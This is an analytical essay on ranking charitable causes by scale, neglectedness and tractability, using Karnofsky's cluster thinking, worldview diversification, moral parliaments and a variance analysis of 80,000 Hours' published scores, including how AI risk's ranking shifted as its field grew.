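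Neglectedness has a larger role in Greaves and MacAskill's argument. They call it crucial, and they aren't sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. They also describe a case in which bednets win. If the future holds 10¹⁴ beings, the chance of AI catastrophe is 0.001% and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk, then $100 spent this way saves 0.001 lives. They consider this combination of assumptions unreasonable but acknowledge that others disagree, and critics have broader doubts about acting on such enormous numbers.

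### Why a ranking should express values

A defender can reply that values go into every ranking, not just these calculations. Nobody can say which cause does the most good without deciding what counts as good and for whom. 80,000 Hours' move to global health depended on deciding that a stranger abroad matters as much as a neighbour, and its later moves depended on extending concern to animals and then to people who don't exist yet. A donor who refused to make any of these moves would also be ranking causes by values, and would probably end up giving to reduce poverty at home.

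On this view, a list should state the values behind it and let readers change them. The guide tells readers that their own ranking "depends on many value judgements and assumptions", and the rubric lets them use their own definition of scale. Someone who gives animals no weight can score the scale of factory farming by its effects on people alone, such as pollution. They can keep the scores for spending but may have to change those for tractability.

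Greaves and MacAskill are among the clearest about which assumptions a reader would have to reject to disagree with them. One is that welfare doesn't count for less merely because it comes later. They say that even a modest discount would defeat their argument. At 1% a year, constant welfare lasting for ever would be worth only about as much as 100 undiscounted years of it. Almost all moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting, but in a survey of economists who specialise in discounting, only 38% agreed that the rate should be zero.

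80,000 Hours is less careful when it writes that problems affecting the future are potentially the largest in scale "nearly no matter what you value". Bostrom, like Greaves and MacAskill, names common views on which the future's size matters much less.

In principle, openness addresses the complaint that rankings conceal the values behind them. But readers can't work out how far a cause would move under their own values without the scores, which 80,000 Hours has stopped publishing.

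Openness about values doesn't answer the complaint that tractability has little influence on the ranking. A new definition of scale changes which causes come first, but it can leave tractability with as little influence as before. To answer the complaint, the defender has to argue that tractability deserves little influence because causes differ much less in tractability than in scale, which is an empirical claim.

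Even if that claim is true, the sceptic is right that a high rank shows little about whether effort works. Greaves and MacAskill had no hard quantitative evidence for the effect of spending on AI safety, so they had to guess, and on their main estimate AI would still rank above bednets if that guess were enormously wrong. Defenders of AI's place on the list therefore need a separate argument about tractability. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* includes one as the last of five steps, after four on how AI could transform and endanger society. The guide names research that seems likely to help at least a bit, but says that progress is much harder to recognise in AI safety than in global health, pandemics or factory farming.

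## The view that no single factor should decide

Someone can agree that scale dominates the product and still refuse to act on the product alone. Holden Karnofsky, who set out the three criteria in 2013, took this position in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). He was explaining a practice that puzzled some readers. GiveWell wanted to do as much good as possible with each dollar, yet it rated its options on several criteria, roughly from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), and preferred those that did well on many of them. In theory, a large enough advantage on one criterion should make up for any weakness on the others, but GiveWell deliberately prevented this.

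### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky calls reasoning with a single model "sequence thinking". The thinker breaks a decision into parts, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever the guesses jointly imply. Multiplying scale, tractability and neglectedness works this way. In "cluster thinking", the thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives, notes what each recommends, and gives more weight to those that seem more trustworthy. The perspectives might include a detailed calculation, expert opinion, and a rough pattern such as "plans like this usually fail".

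The two styles differ most when a shaky argument leads to an extreme conclusion. If an uncertain argument implies that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty, a cluster thinker gives it no more weight than if it had implied a factor of 10.

Karnofsky illustrates this with two charities, one that vaccinates children against rotavirus and one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar, then discounts each estimate. They halve the vaccine estimate because the evidence may be too optimistic, then halve it again because the charity may be badly run, which leaves 25%. They make successive cuts to the space estimate of 95% because it is speculative, 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% because experts prefer vaccines, and 95% because charities like the vaccine one have a better record, which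 leaves 0.0125%. The discounts favour vaccines by a factor of 2,000, but space colonisation still ranks higher if its original estimate was a million times higher.

A cluster thinker considers the same facts and picks the vaccines. The speculative calculation favours space, but the better organisation, the experts and the track record all favour vaccines, and the cluster thinker trusts these more. Karnofsky admits that this approach can look strange, because it may give "this seems like the better organisation" as much weight as "this goal is 200 billion times as important".

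Karnofsky defends the practice partly on the grounds that long calculations easily go wrong. The economist Robin Hanson had argued for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) by listing ten conditions for it to work and giving each a probability of 50% to 80%. Multiplied together, these come to between 0.1% and 11%. But if just one of the conditions has a probability of 1 in 100,000, the true figure is at least 50,000 times lower. Overlooking a condition also always makes the plan look better than it is. Karnofsky therefore expects calculations to overestimate the value of unusual plans.

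He also appeals to forecasting. Good forecasters combine several models and distrust outliers. If one model disagreed with the others by a factor of 10 billion, they would suspect a coding error. This is a good reason to distrust a cost-effectiveness estimate that is far out of line with other evidence about cost-effectiveness. It is a weaker reason to limit scale inside the formula, because scale and tractability measure different things, so a problem can be enormous and hard to solve without either estimate being wrong.

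Karnofsky still sees value in multiplying the factors. In his GiveWell essay, he says the world needs more sequence thinking because it exposes assumptions, corrects for scope neglect and produces ideas that conventional opinion would suppress. He at first resisted some of those ideas, including the case for giving in poor countries rather than rich ones, but accepted them when he saw how much research lay behind them. He uses sequence thinking mostly for exploring and cluster thinking for the final choice.

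### Two causes that swap places

A cap on scale can reverse a ranking. The table compares marsh fever, the invented disease scored earlier, with an invented comet defence programme that has the same budget and staff. Complete success by the programme would cut the risk of human extinction by 1%, but doubling its effort would achieve only 0.1% of that reduction. The last column caps the larger cause's lead on scale at a factor of ten, or 2 points.

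| Cause | Scale | Neglectedness | Tractability | Total | Total with scale lead capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comet defence | 14 | 8 | 2 | 24 | 20 |
| Marsh fever | 8 | 8 | 6 | 22 | 22 |

Comet defence is 1,000 times as big a problem as marsh fever and a hundredth as tractable, so an extra dollar does ten times as much good there. If scale is capped at a factor of ten, marsh fever comes out ten times better. Comet defence ranks first only if the cap is above 100. If tractability were also capped at a factor of ten, the two causes would tie.

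Karnofsky's own approach is less mechanical than this. He limits an argument's influence because the argument is uncertain, whatever the size of its numbers. A 1,000-fold lead based on good measurements could count in full, so the best way to raise comet defence's ranking would be to improve the evidence about comets.

### Dividing the money between worldviews

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, applied a similar idea to its budget. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. The beliefs can concern facts, morality or how to handle uncertainty. Under worldview diversification, the foundation would put substantial money behind each worldview it finds highly plausible and look for the best opportunities by that worldview's standards.

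His main example compares hens with people. GiveWell estimated at the time that the Against Malaria Foundation could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns aimed at companies spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, at a cent each. The campaigns then do 10,000 times as much good as the malaria charity for someone who values a hen's year as highly as a person's. They do 100 times as much for someone who values the person's year 100 times as highly, and none at all for someone who thinks hens don't matter. (At 12 hens per dollar, the figure implied by 80,000 Hours' more recent account of one campaign, the largest of these ratios would be about 600.)

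Karnofsky gives several reasons for dividing the money, though he also sets out the argument that maximising expected value would seem to favour giving it all to the hen campaigns. Even a 1% chance that the factor of 10,000 is right makes them 100 times better in expectation. He accepts that a foundation, unlike an investor, has no special reason to fear coming away with nothing.

One reason to spread money across worldviews is diminishing returns. He guessed that ten times the money would do only about twice the good in causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk. If there are ten worldviews, and one is five times as good as each of the others, splitting the money into ten equal shares and giving one to each produces 9 units of good from the ordinary worldviews and 5 from the best, or 14 in total. Giving all ten shares to the best one produces twice 5, or 10.

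By the same calculation, concentrating the money is better than diversifying if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others. Diminishing returns therefore can't justify diversifying when one worldview looks 10,000 times better, and Karnofsky makes the same point about differences of several orders of magnitude. He considered the plausible worldviews roughly comparable after allowing for doubts about the whole method of calculating expected value, and he connected this judgement to cluster thinking. So the argument from diminishing returns depends on having already declined to take the largest numbers at face value.

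Another of Karnofsky's arguments doesn't require calculating a common total. Suppose people with different values had to agree on how to spend money before they knew which of them would be rich. They might agree that anyone who became very rich would also fund the others' most important causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. On Karnofsky's guess about returns, the rich person would lose about half of what they could otherwise achieve by their own standards, while the others would gain far more by theirs. Supporting many causes also has practical benefits, since a foundation with staff in many fields can change direction quickly if its views change and can advise donors who don't share its best guess.

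The present statement of the policy, Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, names four worldviews:

- Global health and wellbeing, which favours measurable gains, often for the world's poorest people.
- Global catastrophic risk, which favours preventing unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm or permanently limit what humanity can become.
- Scientific and technological progress, which favours improvements in research and innovation that build on each other.
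- An animal-inclusive worldview, which extends moral concern to animals.

In 2016, Karnofsky started from expected value and mentioned in passing that there may be no meaningful way to compare the good done under different moralities. Coefficient Giving now regards this as the most compelling argument for diversifying, while acknowledging that it is philosophically controversial. The foundation generally sets each worldview's share of funding by how credible it finds that worldview overall, without a precise formula. It accepts that the result won't maximise impact by any single standard. It also thinks small donors, or donors with firm convictions, can reasonably choose one area.

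Dividing the budget this way means that bednets and hens don't compete directly with far-future causes and their huge numbers. But scale can still decide comparisons within a worldview, such as AI against asteroids. And because the worldviews correspond closely to groups of causes, a cause's funding depends heavily on its worldview's share. Factory farming could become ten times as tractable without changing the animal-inclusive share. In *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund*, Rethink Priorities (2026) makes the related complaint that a split by cause area can go out of date as the best opportunities fill up. The organisation uses a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model instead.

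### Moral parliaments

A foundation that wants a more explicit procedure can imagine a parliament in which each moral view gets delegates in proportion to how likely the foundation thinks the view is to be right. The delegates then decide how to spend the money. Rethink Priorities built an online tool that simulates this.

In the tool, a worldview is a set of weights on several questions: which species count, whether future people count as much as present ones, whether preventing harm matters more than creating benefits, what makes an outcome good, and how much risk to accept. For each of 19 invented projects, the tool records who benefits and how, how much value success would create, and how likely the project is to fail or backfire. It combines the two sets of numbers to calculate how strongly each worldview supports each project. The user then picks a rule for turning that support into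 a budget.

Rethink Priorities based its model of the effective altruism community on a 2019 survey in which about two thirds of respondents identified most with utilitarianism. It gave utilitarians of various kinds two thirds of the parliament's seats, and a quarter of those went to negative utilitarians, who care about reducing suffering but not about adding pleasure. The parliament chose among nine projects: three in global health and development, three in animal welfare and three in catastrophic risk. The same delegates produced very different budgets under different rules.

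| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| My favourite theory | Follow the view with the most support | Catastrophic risk projects |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | Average the views' support for each project, weighted by seats | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Look for a project that many views rank highly | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Look for a budget that many views find acceptable | A spread, with little for standard global health projects |
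| Moral marketplace | Each view spends its own share | The widest spread |
| Nash bargaining | Each view has a share and can bargain with the others | Almost the same as the marketplace |

A moral parliament doesn't guarantee a diverse budget, because averaging lets a view with very high stakes pull the result towards the project it ranks highest, much as scale does in the three-factor formula. Giving each view its own share of the budget prevents this. Rethink Priorities concludes that the choice of rule matters a great deal, which leaves the donor uncertain about which rule to use as well as about morality.

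Scale can still change the tool's results. One hypothetical project, the Cassandra Fund, raises public awareness of existential threats to get safety laws passed. By default its scale is more than 1,000 times that of a tuberculosis project, yet it did poorly in a parliament that represented all the worldviews equally. When Rethink Priorities multiplied its scale by ten, expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining both favoured it. Approval voting still did not, because some delegates care only about people who already exist, and no increase in the value of the future changes their view.

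But Rethink Priorities could make even an arts project the top choice of almost every worldview in the parliament by raising the project's scale enough. It had picked the default scale values partly because they gave intuitive rankings, so the Cassandra Fund's poor result at the default setting is not independent evidence that huge scale can be outvoted.

### Ratings with a narrow range

Many people limit the influence of scale without a theory for doing so, because they rate every factor on the same short range. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) rates a dozen research problems from one to three dots each for importance, neglectedness and tractability. A problem gets one dot for importance if progress would reduce the risk of catastrophes, two if it would directly reduce risks from potential permanent catastrophes, and three if those permanent catastrophes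 are among the more plausible ones. The difference between a permanent catastrophe and one from which humanity recovers may therefore be a single dot, though to a longtermist the permanent one could be millions of times worse.

That does little harm here, because they were advising researchers on what to study within one field, where problems probably differ less than malaria and AI do, and they call the table a rough sketch. The same dots would be much more misleading in a comparison of whole causes.

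*The Three Axes of Success* (Chen, 2026), a framework for choosing careers, rates options from 0 to 5 and multiplies the ratings. Its fourth factor, personal fit, is how well the work suits the person. Chen gives ratings for three examples, from which the products can be calculated.

| Option | Scale | Neglectedness | Tractability | Personal fit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate awareness campaigns | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
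| Testing poor housing for lead | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 128 |
| AI safety research internship | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 180 |

Lead testing beats climate campaigning by a factor of 6.4. On these ratings, climate change is only two and a half times as big a problem as lead in poor housing, while lead testing is 16 times better on the other three factors combined. Climate campaigning would therefore come first if climate change were more than 16 times as big, which is easy to believe of a global problem with long-term consequences. However, the ratings also compress differences in neglectedness, where lead testing scores only four times as high and the real gap in resources may be far larger. Using the true proportions could therefore move the result either way.

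Chen says the framework's numbers need only put options in order, not measure the gaps between them, but multiplying the numbers makes the gaps affect the result. Replacing every 5 for scale with a 50 would keep the options in the same order on scale but lift climate campaigning above lead testing, by 200 to 128. Giving the factors equal ranges does stop scale from dominating, but only by discarding information about how much bigger one problem is than another, and the resulting order partly reflects how someone labelled the ratings.

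### Can separate scores rank anything?

Keeping the factors separate avoids this difficulty, but if one cause scores higher on importance and another on tractability, the scores alone don't determine which to fund. In the comments on *Should you still use the ITN framework?*, one person defended separate scores as a form of cluster thinking, which stops any one factor from dominating. A sceptic replied by asking how to compare an intervention that scores 10 for importance, 1 for tractability and 1 for neglectedness with another that scores 1, 2 and 2. Multiplication favours the first, with a product of 10 against 4, although the second scores higher on tractability and neglectedness.

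The defender's case was about robustness, meaning how well a conclusion survives changes in the estimates. Revising one subjective probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million can turn a fantastic deal into a terrible one, so the defender wasn't sure that a complete ranking is always worth having. The sceptic proposed putting error bars on the three numbers and still multiplying them, or doing something similar.

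This example supports the sceptic. Suppose the first intervention's score of 10 might be a mistake for 1, while the second's score of 4 is certain. The first still has the higher expected value if the chance that the 10 is right exceeds one third. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't justify ignoring a high score. The defender must also claim that high scores tend to be too high, which Karnofsky's argument about overlooked conditions supports. But if he is right, people could lower the inflated estimates and then multiply.

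Capping the advantage a cause gets from scale can also make the ranking circular. Suppose cause A is 100 times as big as B, and B is 100 times as big as C. On the other two factors combined, B is 5 times as good as A, and C is 5 times as good as B. If a lead on scale can count for at most a factor of ten, A beats B by 10 to 5, and B beats C by the same margin. But C is 25 times as good as A on the other factors, so C beats A by 25 to 10. A fixed ceiling on the scale score avoids this problem, but it treats every cause above the ceiling as equally large.

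### Whether the limits are value assumptions

Some limits on how much scale counts depend on empirical claims. If speculative estimates usually turn out too high, a donor should mark them down, and could in principle use the record of past estimates to work out by how much. No such record exists for effects on the far future, so a donor who caps those estimates at 10 rather than 1,000 is relying on judgement.

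Budget shares are more plainly value assumptions. How much credence to give a view on which animals count is a moral question, and Coefficient Giving says that more information can't settle such disagreements. The agreement between people who don't know who will be rich depends on an idea of fairness that some moral views reject. Whether to follow the most popular view or give every view some money is also a moral question.

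Values have a less abrupt effect under this approach. In Karnofsky's example, raising the weight given to hens from zero to a hundredth of a person's takes cage campaigns from worthless to 100 times better than bednets. By contrast, in a parliament where each view spends its own share, raising the animal-inclusive view from 10% to 20% of the seats moves a tenth of the budget. But readers can replace a published scale estimate they dispute and redo the multiplication, whereas a share that a foundation set without a formula gives them no calculation to redo.

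## How much of the difference between causes comes from scale

Much of the argument so far assumes that scale would decide the ranking unless its influence were limited. Anyone with a table of scores can check this. The sceptic claims that causes' totals differ widely mainly because the causes differ so much in scale. We can test that claim by measuring how much each factor contributes to the differences between totals.

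Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the usual measure of how much a set of numbers differ. It suits this framework because a cause's total is the sum of three scores, and the variance of a sum can be split into a part for each score.

### Splitting the variance of the totals

Let S, N and T be a cause's scores for scale, neglectedness and tractability, each measured from the average of all the causes on the list. A cause that scores 2 points above average on scale has S = 2. Its total then lies S + N + T from the average total, and squaring this gives

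(S + N + T)² = S² + N² + T² + 2SN + 2ST + 2NT

Averaging both sides over every cause on the list turns the squares into variances and the products into covariances:

Var(total) = Var(S) + Var(N) + Var(T) + 2Cov(S,N) + 2Cov(S,T) + 2Cov(N,T)

The variances measure how far apart causes lie on each factor. The covariances measure whether two factors move together. Cov(S,N) is positive if big problems tend to be short of money and negative if they tend to be crowded. Each covariance appears twice and involves two factors, so it is natural to credit it once to each of them:

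Scale's share = [Var(S) + Cov(S,N) + Cov(S,T)] ÷ Var(total)

Scale's share starts with the spread of its own scores. It rises if causes that score high on scale also tend to score high on the other factors, and falls if they tend to score low on them. The three factors' shares add up to 100%, but a factor's share is negative if causes that score high on it tend to have low totals.

In the earlier case where spending rises in exact proportion to scale, N = −S for every cause. Cov(S,N) then equals −Var(S), so scale's share is zero if neither factor is related to tractability.

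### What the scoring ranges imply

If causes' scores on a factor are spread evenly across a range of R points, the variance of those scores is R²/12. The rubric's ranges of 16, 12 and 8 points give variances of about 21.3, 12 and 5.3. If the factors are uncorrelated, the variance of the total score is the sum of these, 38.7. Scale accounts for 21.3 of that, which is the 55% mentioned earlier. The table shows how the shares change with different ranges. Its last column gives the approximate chance that, of two randomly chosen causes, the one with the higher scale score also has the higher total.

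| Orders of magnitude covered by scale, neglectedness and tractability | Scale's share | Neglectedness's share | Tractability's share | Bigger problem ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 6 and 4 (the rubric) | 55% | 31% | 14% | 77% of pairs |
| 8, 6 and 2 | 62% | 35% | 4% | 79% of pairs |
| 30, 6 and 2 | 96% | 4% | Under 1% | 93% of pairs |

With the rubric's own ranges, scale has the most influence on the ranking, but ranking causes by scale alone would put nearly a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order, so scale falls well short of deciding the ranking almost entirely. Some people think tractability's real spread is closer to two orders of magnitude. Narrowing it to that range barely increases scale's influence, because tractability already accounted for so little of the difference between causes.

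Widening the range of scale makes a far bigger difference. Thirty orders of magnitude is roughly the gap between saving three lives, the bottom row of the rubric, and saving the 10³² future lives that Tarsney and Thomas take from Bostrom's figures. With the other two ranges at six and two orders, scale would have to span about 19 orders to account for 90% of the variance.

But real causes aren't spread evenly along such a range. They may form two clusters, one of problems that affect people alive now and another, many orders of magnitude larger in scale, of problems that could end civilisation. Scale would then decide every comparison between the clusters but might decide few within them. Ranges can't show whether causes cluster this way, so the test has to use the scores of actual causes.

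### The scores 80,000 Hours published

Todd (2017) published scores for ten problems in *80,000 Hours*, the book edition of the organisation's career guide. The maximum scores were then 14 for scale, 11 for neglectedness and 5 for tractability. The totals below are sums of his scores.

| Problem | Scale | Neglectedness | Tractability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 14 | 11 | 2 | 27 |
| Promoting effective altruism | 13 | 10 | 3.5 | 26.5 |
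| Global priorities research | 11 | 11 | 3 | 25 |
| Factory farming | 11 | 8 | 4 | 23 |
| Biosecurity | 12 | 6 | 4 | 22 |
| Nuclear security | 14 | 5 | 3 | 22 |
| Smoking in the developing world | 11 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| Climate change (extreme risks) | 13 | 3 | 4 | 20 |
| Health in poor countries | 13 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Land use reform | 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 |

Applying the variance formula to these ten rows gives a result that neither the sceptic nor the defender of scale would have predicted.

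| Factor | Lowest and highest score | Standard deviation (points) | Correlation with the total | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 10 and 14 | 1.3 | 0.30 | 16% |
| Neglectedness | 2 and 11 | 3.0 | 0.86 | 101% |
| Tractability | 2 and 5 | 0.8 | −0.53 | −17% |

Neglectedness affects this ranking the most. The ten problems span four and a half orders of magnitude in neglectedness but only two in scale. Tractability's share of the difference between problems is negative because the more tractable problems tended to rank lower.

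Giving every problem the average score on one factor and then ranking them again leads to the same conclusion. When neglectedness scores are made equal, health in poor countries moves from joint last to first, and AI risk drops to joint fifth. When scale scores are made equal, the top three problems reverse order: global priorities research, promoting effective altruism, then AI risk. Making tractability scores equal leaves the top three unchanged. In Todd's totals, one problem outscores the other in 41 pairs. Equal neglectedness scores reverse the order of 21 of those pairs, equal scale scores reverse 5, and equal tractability scores reverse none.

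AI risk scores 7 points higher than health in poor countries, which matches the more than thousandfold difference that Effective Altruism Concepts reports. AI gains 1 point from scale and 9 from neglectedness, and loses 3 on tractability. Its lead therefore comes mainly from the difference between a budget of under $10 million for AI risk and one of $300 billion for health, though a reader who saw a longtermist organisation rate AI a thousand times above malaria and tuberculosis would probably attribute it to the size of the future.

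Oddities in the scores could hide the influence of scale. AI risk and nuclear security both got the maximum for scale, so the table couldn't show whether one was far bigger than the other. Todd put the risk of extinction from AI at about 10% over 200 years, and thought a research programme could cut it by at least one percentage point. The later rubric gives 14 points for a 1% cut and 16 for a 10% cut, so AI's 14 seems to reflect what research might achieve rather than the size of the whole problem. Raising it to 16 would nearly double scale's share, to 31%, and leave neglectedness with 85%.

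The tractability scores predate the redefinition in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems*, so nobody had yet set how many points a tenfold difference in tractability was worth. Doubling every tractability score would put promoting effective altruism first and AI second, but neglectedness would still account for 98% of the variance.

The result is much more sensitive to values. AI scores within a point of global health on scale because the scores use a modest exchange rate between extinction risk and years of healthy life. Suppose someone gives extinction a thousand times more weight and adds 6 points to AI, nuclear security, biosecurity and climate change, the problems whose scale rests on the possible collapse of civilisation. Scale's share then rises from 16% to 80%, and neglectedness's falls to 30%. This calculation leaves the two community-building causes unchanged,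 though they would gain too because they steer people towards those four. The scores therefore refute scale dominance only at the exchange rate used to set them. Many longtermists would give extinction more weight, and for them the sceptic's description would be about right.

### Which causes get onto the list

A factor's share of the variance depends on which causes someone chose to list. A blog post from the time, *Best problems to work on?*, plotted the problems in three dimensions and remarked that a cloud of smaller problems must lie off to one side. Adding one of these as an eleventh cause, with 2 points for scale (about what turning 10,000 people vegan would earn in the later rubric) and average scores on the other factors, raises scale's share from 16% to 66%.

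Two of the ten causes, global priorities research and promoting effective altruism, are odd entries because they are ways of directing help to other problems. Without them, neglectedness still accounts for 98% of the variance among the remaining eight, compared with 26% for scale and −24% for tractability.

Scale may have had most of its effect before anyone scored the problems. Every problem in Todd's table has a total of at least 20. Neglectedness and tractability together could contribute at most 16 points, so a problem needed at least 4 points for scale to reach 20. All ten listed problems have 10 or more points for scale. Problems seem to need a high scale score to make the list, and those on it seem to differ mostly in how crowded they are.

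Shortlisting also creates negative correlations between factors that are unrelated across all causes. For example, if nine causes cover every combination of 1, 2 or 3 points for scale and 1, 2 or 3 for neglectedness, the two factors have no correlation. A shortlist of the causes with a total of 4 or more contains six of them. It includes big crowded problems and small neglected ones but no small crowded ones, and the correlation within it is −0.5.

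80,000 Hours deliberately favors neglected problems. It describes its current list as a search for the problems furthest from getting the attention they need, and says it would have to move a problem down if working on it became common sense. In the 2017 table, the correlation between neglectedness and tractability is −0.70. Shortlisting probably explains some of that, but funders also favor problems with methods that work. Todd describes health in poor countries as mostly a matter of expanding treatments already known to work, and it is the most crowded field in the table. On AI, he wrote that it was quite unclear how to approach the problem, and few people had tried.

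A negative covariance subtracts the same amount from both factors' contributions, so the factor that varies less loses a larger proportion of its contribution. In Todd's table that factor is tractability, whose share falls below zero. A negative covariance can also raise scale's share. If scale and neglectedness were correlated at −0.5 across the full ranges of the rubric, scale's share would rise from 55% to 59% and neglectedness's would fall from 31% to 18%. Tractability's share would then be 24%, more than neglectedness's, even though its spread hadn't changed.

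If a factor explains little of the difference between shortlisted causes, that is weak evidence that it is unimportant. A hospital that hires only doctors with high exam marks may find that marks hardly predict who does well there, but it would be a mistake to stop considering marks when hiring.

### What it takes to overturn an order

The scores are rough, and adding three of them compounds the errors, so knowing which total is higher isn't enough. 80,000 Hours therefore looks for a gap of four points, which amounts to a factor of 100, before it trusts a ranking.

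This rule gives tractability little influence. If causes are spread evenly across the rubric's ranges, two random causes differ by at least 4 points on scale 56% of the time, on neglectedness 44% of the time, and on tractability 25% of the time. If tractability covers only two orders of magnitude, two causes can differ by 4 points only when they are at opposite extremes, which almost never happens.

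Reversing a ranking is harder still. Suppose one cause leads another by 4 points on scale and neglectedness combined. The second cause would need an 8-point advantage on tractability, the entire range, to finish 4 points ahead, a margin that 80,000 Hours would trust. Doubling the effort would have to solve all of the second problem but only 0.01% of the first. If tractability varies by only two orders of magnitude, a difference in tractability can at most reduce a 4-point lead to a tie.

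Tractability can still change what a careful person concludes. If it reduces one cause's lead from 6 points to 2, a clear lead becomes a narrow one, and someone choosing a career might then go by personal fit instead. And when two causes are equal on scale and neglectedness, only tractability separates them.

In Todd's table, 17 of the 45 pairs of causes differ by 4 points or more, and the higher cause in each is AI risk, promoting effective altruism or global priorities research. If every cause is given the same tractability score, all 17 gaps are still at least 4 points. With equal scale scores, 10 are, and with equal neglectedness scores, none are. The sceptic is right that someone could use these scores to rank the ten problems with almost no idea of how solvable they are, but most of the ranking comes from the problems' budgets, which the neglectedness scores reflect.

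An older list suggests that tractability once had more influence. 80,000 Hours' *Which cause is most effective?* rated eleven causes from 1 to 5 on each factor and put global catastrophic risks third. It gave them 2 for tractability, tied for the lowest rating, and cited this as one reason for preferring prioritisation research and the promotion of effective altruism, which both had 4. But those two causes also had 5 for importance, against 4 for catastrophic risks, and all three had the same rating for crowding. Catastrophic risks would still have trailed them by a point if their tractability ratings had been equal. The ratings were also meant only to compare causes on the same factor, so a point of importance may not have been worth the same as a point of tractability.

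### Factory farming against global health

Neglectedness can also reverse a clear result from the other two factors. On Todd's scores, health in poor countries leads factory farming by 2 points on scale and 1 on tractability, which makes it about 30 times as good a cause before counting neglectedness. But factory farming leads by 6 points on neglectedness, a factor of 1,000, so it ends up about 30 times better overall.

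The neglectedness gap has barely narrowed since then. With current spending of $400 million a year, against $300 billion for health, factory farming still leads by just under 6 points, and 80,000 Hours' *Factory farming* puts the number of people working on the problem at about 3,000. 80,000 Hours still tends to think people can do more good on factory farming than on global health, citing both its neglect and the number of individuals affected. For anyone who counts animals heavily, scale now also favors factory farming, so the older scores are a clearer example of one factor outweighing the others. Todd scored only attempts to make Americans care enough about animals to become vegetarian or vegan, which lowered the scale of the problem.

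A good objection to the comparison is that the $300 billion is everything India and the least developed countries spend on health, adjusted for local prices, while the factory farming figure covers only people and money directed against the problem. Much of the health spending must go to ordinary clinics and hospitals that have little to do with what a donor would fund. If a tenth of it is for work a donor might otherwise fund, factory farming's lead falls from 3 points to 1, and if only a hundredth is, health leads by 1 point.

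Todd made this kind of adjustment for climate change. He estimated total spending at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year but counted only a tenth of it, because much of the money would have been spent anyway, didn't address the extreme risks or went to poor projects. He mentions no such discount in his note on health. He also gave factory farming and promoting effective altruism the same spending range, $10 million to $100 million, but scored them 8 and 10 respectively. Deciding which dollars to count can change a score by 2 points or more, even though neglectedness looks like the most factual of the three factors and budgets are often public. Still, when spending on two causes differs by a factor of a thousand, neglectedness matters even if people disagree a lot about definitions.

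### AI risk as its field filled up

The history of AI risk seems to be evidence against neglectedness determining the rankings. AI risk ranked first in the 2017 table largely because almost nobody worked on it. Far more people work on it now, and it is still at the top.

In 80,000 Hours' 2022 profile of AI risk, Benjamin Hilton estimated that about 300 people worldwide were working directly on reducing the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe. 80,000 Hours now cites a 2025 count of 1,100, which it suspects is too low, and itself estimates a few thousand. Growth from 300 to 1,100 people lowers AI's neglectedness score by about 1 point, and growth from 300 to 3,000 lowers it by 2.

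Some of this growth comes from a change in who gets counted. Hilton left out people still training for the work, people at organisations like his own who write about it, and anyone working on AI safety problems that don't threaten humanity's survival. The 2025 count covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety, whereas the estimate of a few thousand includes anyone focused on the most important risks from very capable AI. Hilton's 90% confidence interval for 2022 ran from 100 to 1,500 people. If the true figure is 3,000 now, AI has lost little more than half a point since 2022 if we start from the top of that interval, and 3 points if we start from the bottom.

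We can't tell from the published scores how much of the difference between causes comes from scale, because 80,000 Hours changed its scoring method as well as its estimates. In 2017, AI had 11 points for neglectedness, based on annual funding of $1 million to $10 million. In the 2018 scores that Sadoff quotes, it had 7, although the funding figure of $9 million was still within the 2017 range.

Spending figures for AI cover a longer period than headcounts. Spending was between $1 million and $10 million in Todd's 2017 table and about $50 million in 2020, by Hilton's estimate, a loss of 1.4 to 3.4 points. If the field then grew tenfold after 2022 and spending grew as fast as headcount, AI has lost 3.4 to 5.4 points since 2017. Factory farming also became more crowded. Its workforce grew from about 1,000 to 3,000, a loss of 1 point, and its funding rose from between $10 million and $20 million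 to $400 million, a loss of about 3 points.

AI led factory farming by 4 points in 2017. If only neglectedness had changed since then, the lead would now be between just under 4 points and slightly below zero. Any lead in that range is a close call by 80,000 Hours' own rule, yet its list has AI first and factory farming well below.

Other estimates also changed over the same years in ways that favoured AI as a cause, which could explain this. Todd's 10% risk of extinction was over 200 years. Hilton put the risk of an existential catastrophe, a broader category, at about 10% within 100 years, while noting that some experts' estimates were as low as 0.5% and others were much higher than 50%. 80,000 Hours has since come to think that AI as capable as people at most intellectual work could arrive within a decade, which makes the problem more urgent.

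Views of tractability also became more optimistic. In 2017, Todd reported that solutions were thought to be decades away and that some people disputed whether anyone could usefully work on the problem yet. Five years later, Hilton called the problem moderately tractable. He also mentioned a shortage of experienced people to train newcomers, since the field had barely existed ten years earlier. A larger field has more experienced people, so growth that makes a problem less neglected may also make it easier to solve.

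The boundary of the problem changed too. The single entry for AI has become several, including one for the moral status of digital minds. 80,000 Hours describes work on AI-enabled power grabs as a completely new field with only a handful of people. An entry that narrow can be as neglected as all of AI risk was in 2017, although its scale should also be smaller.

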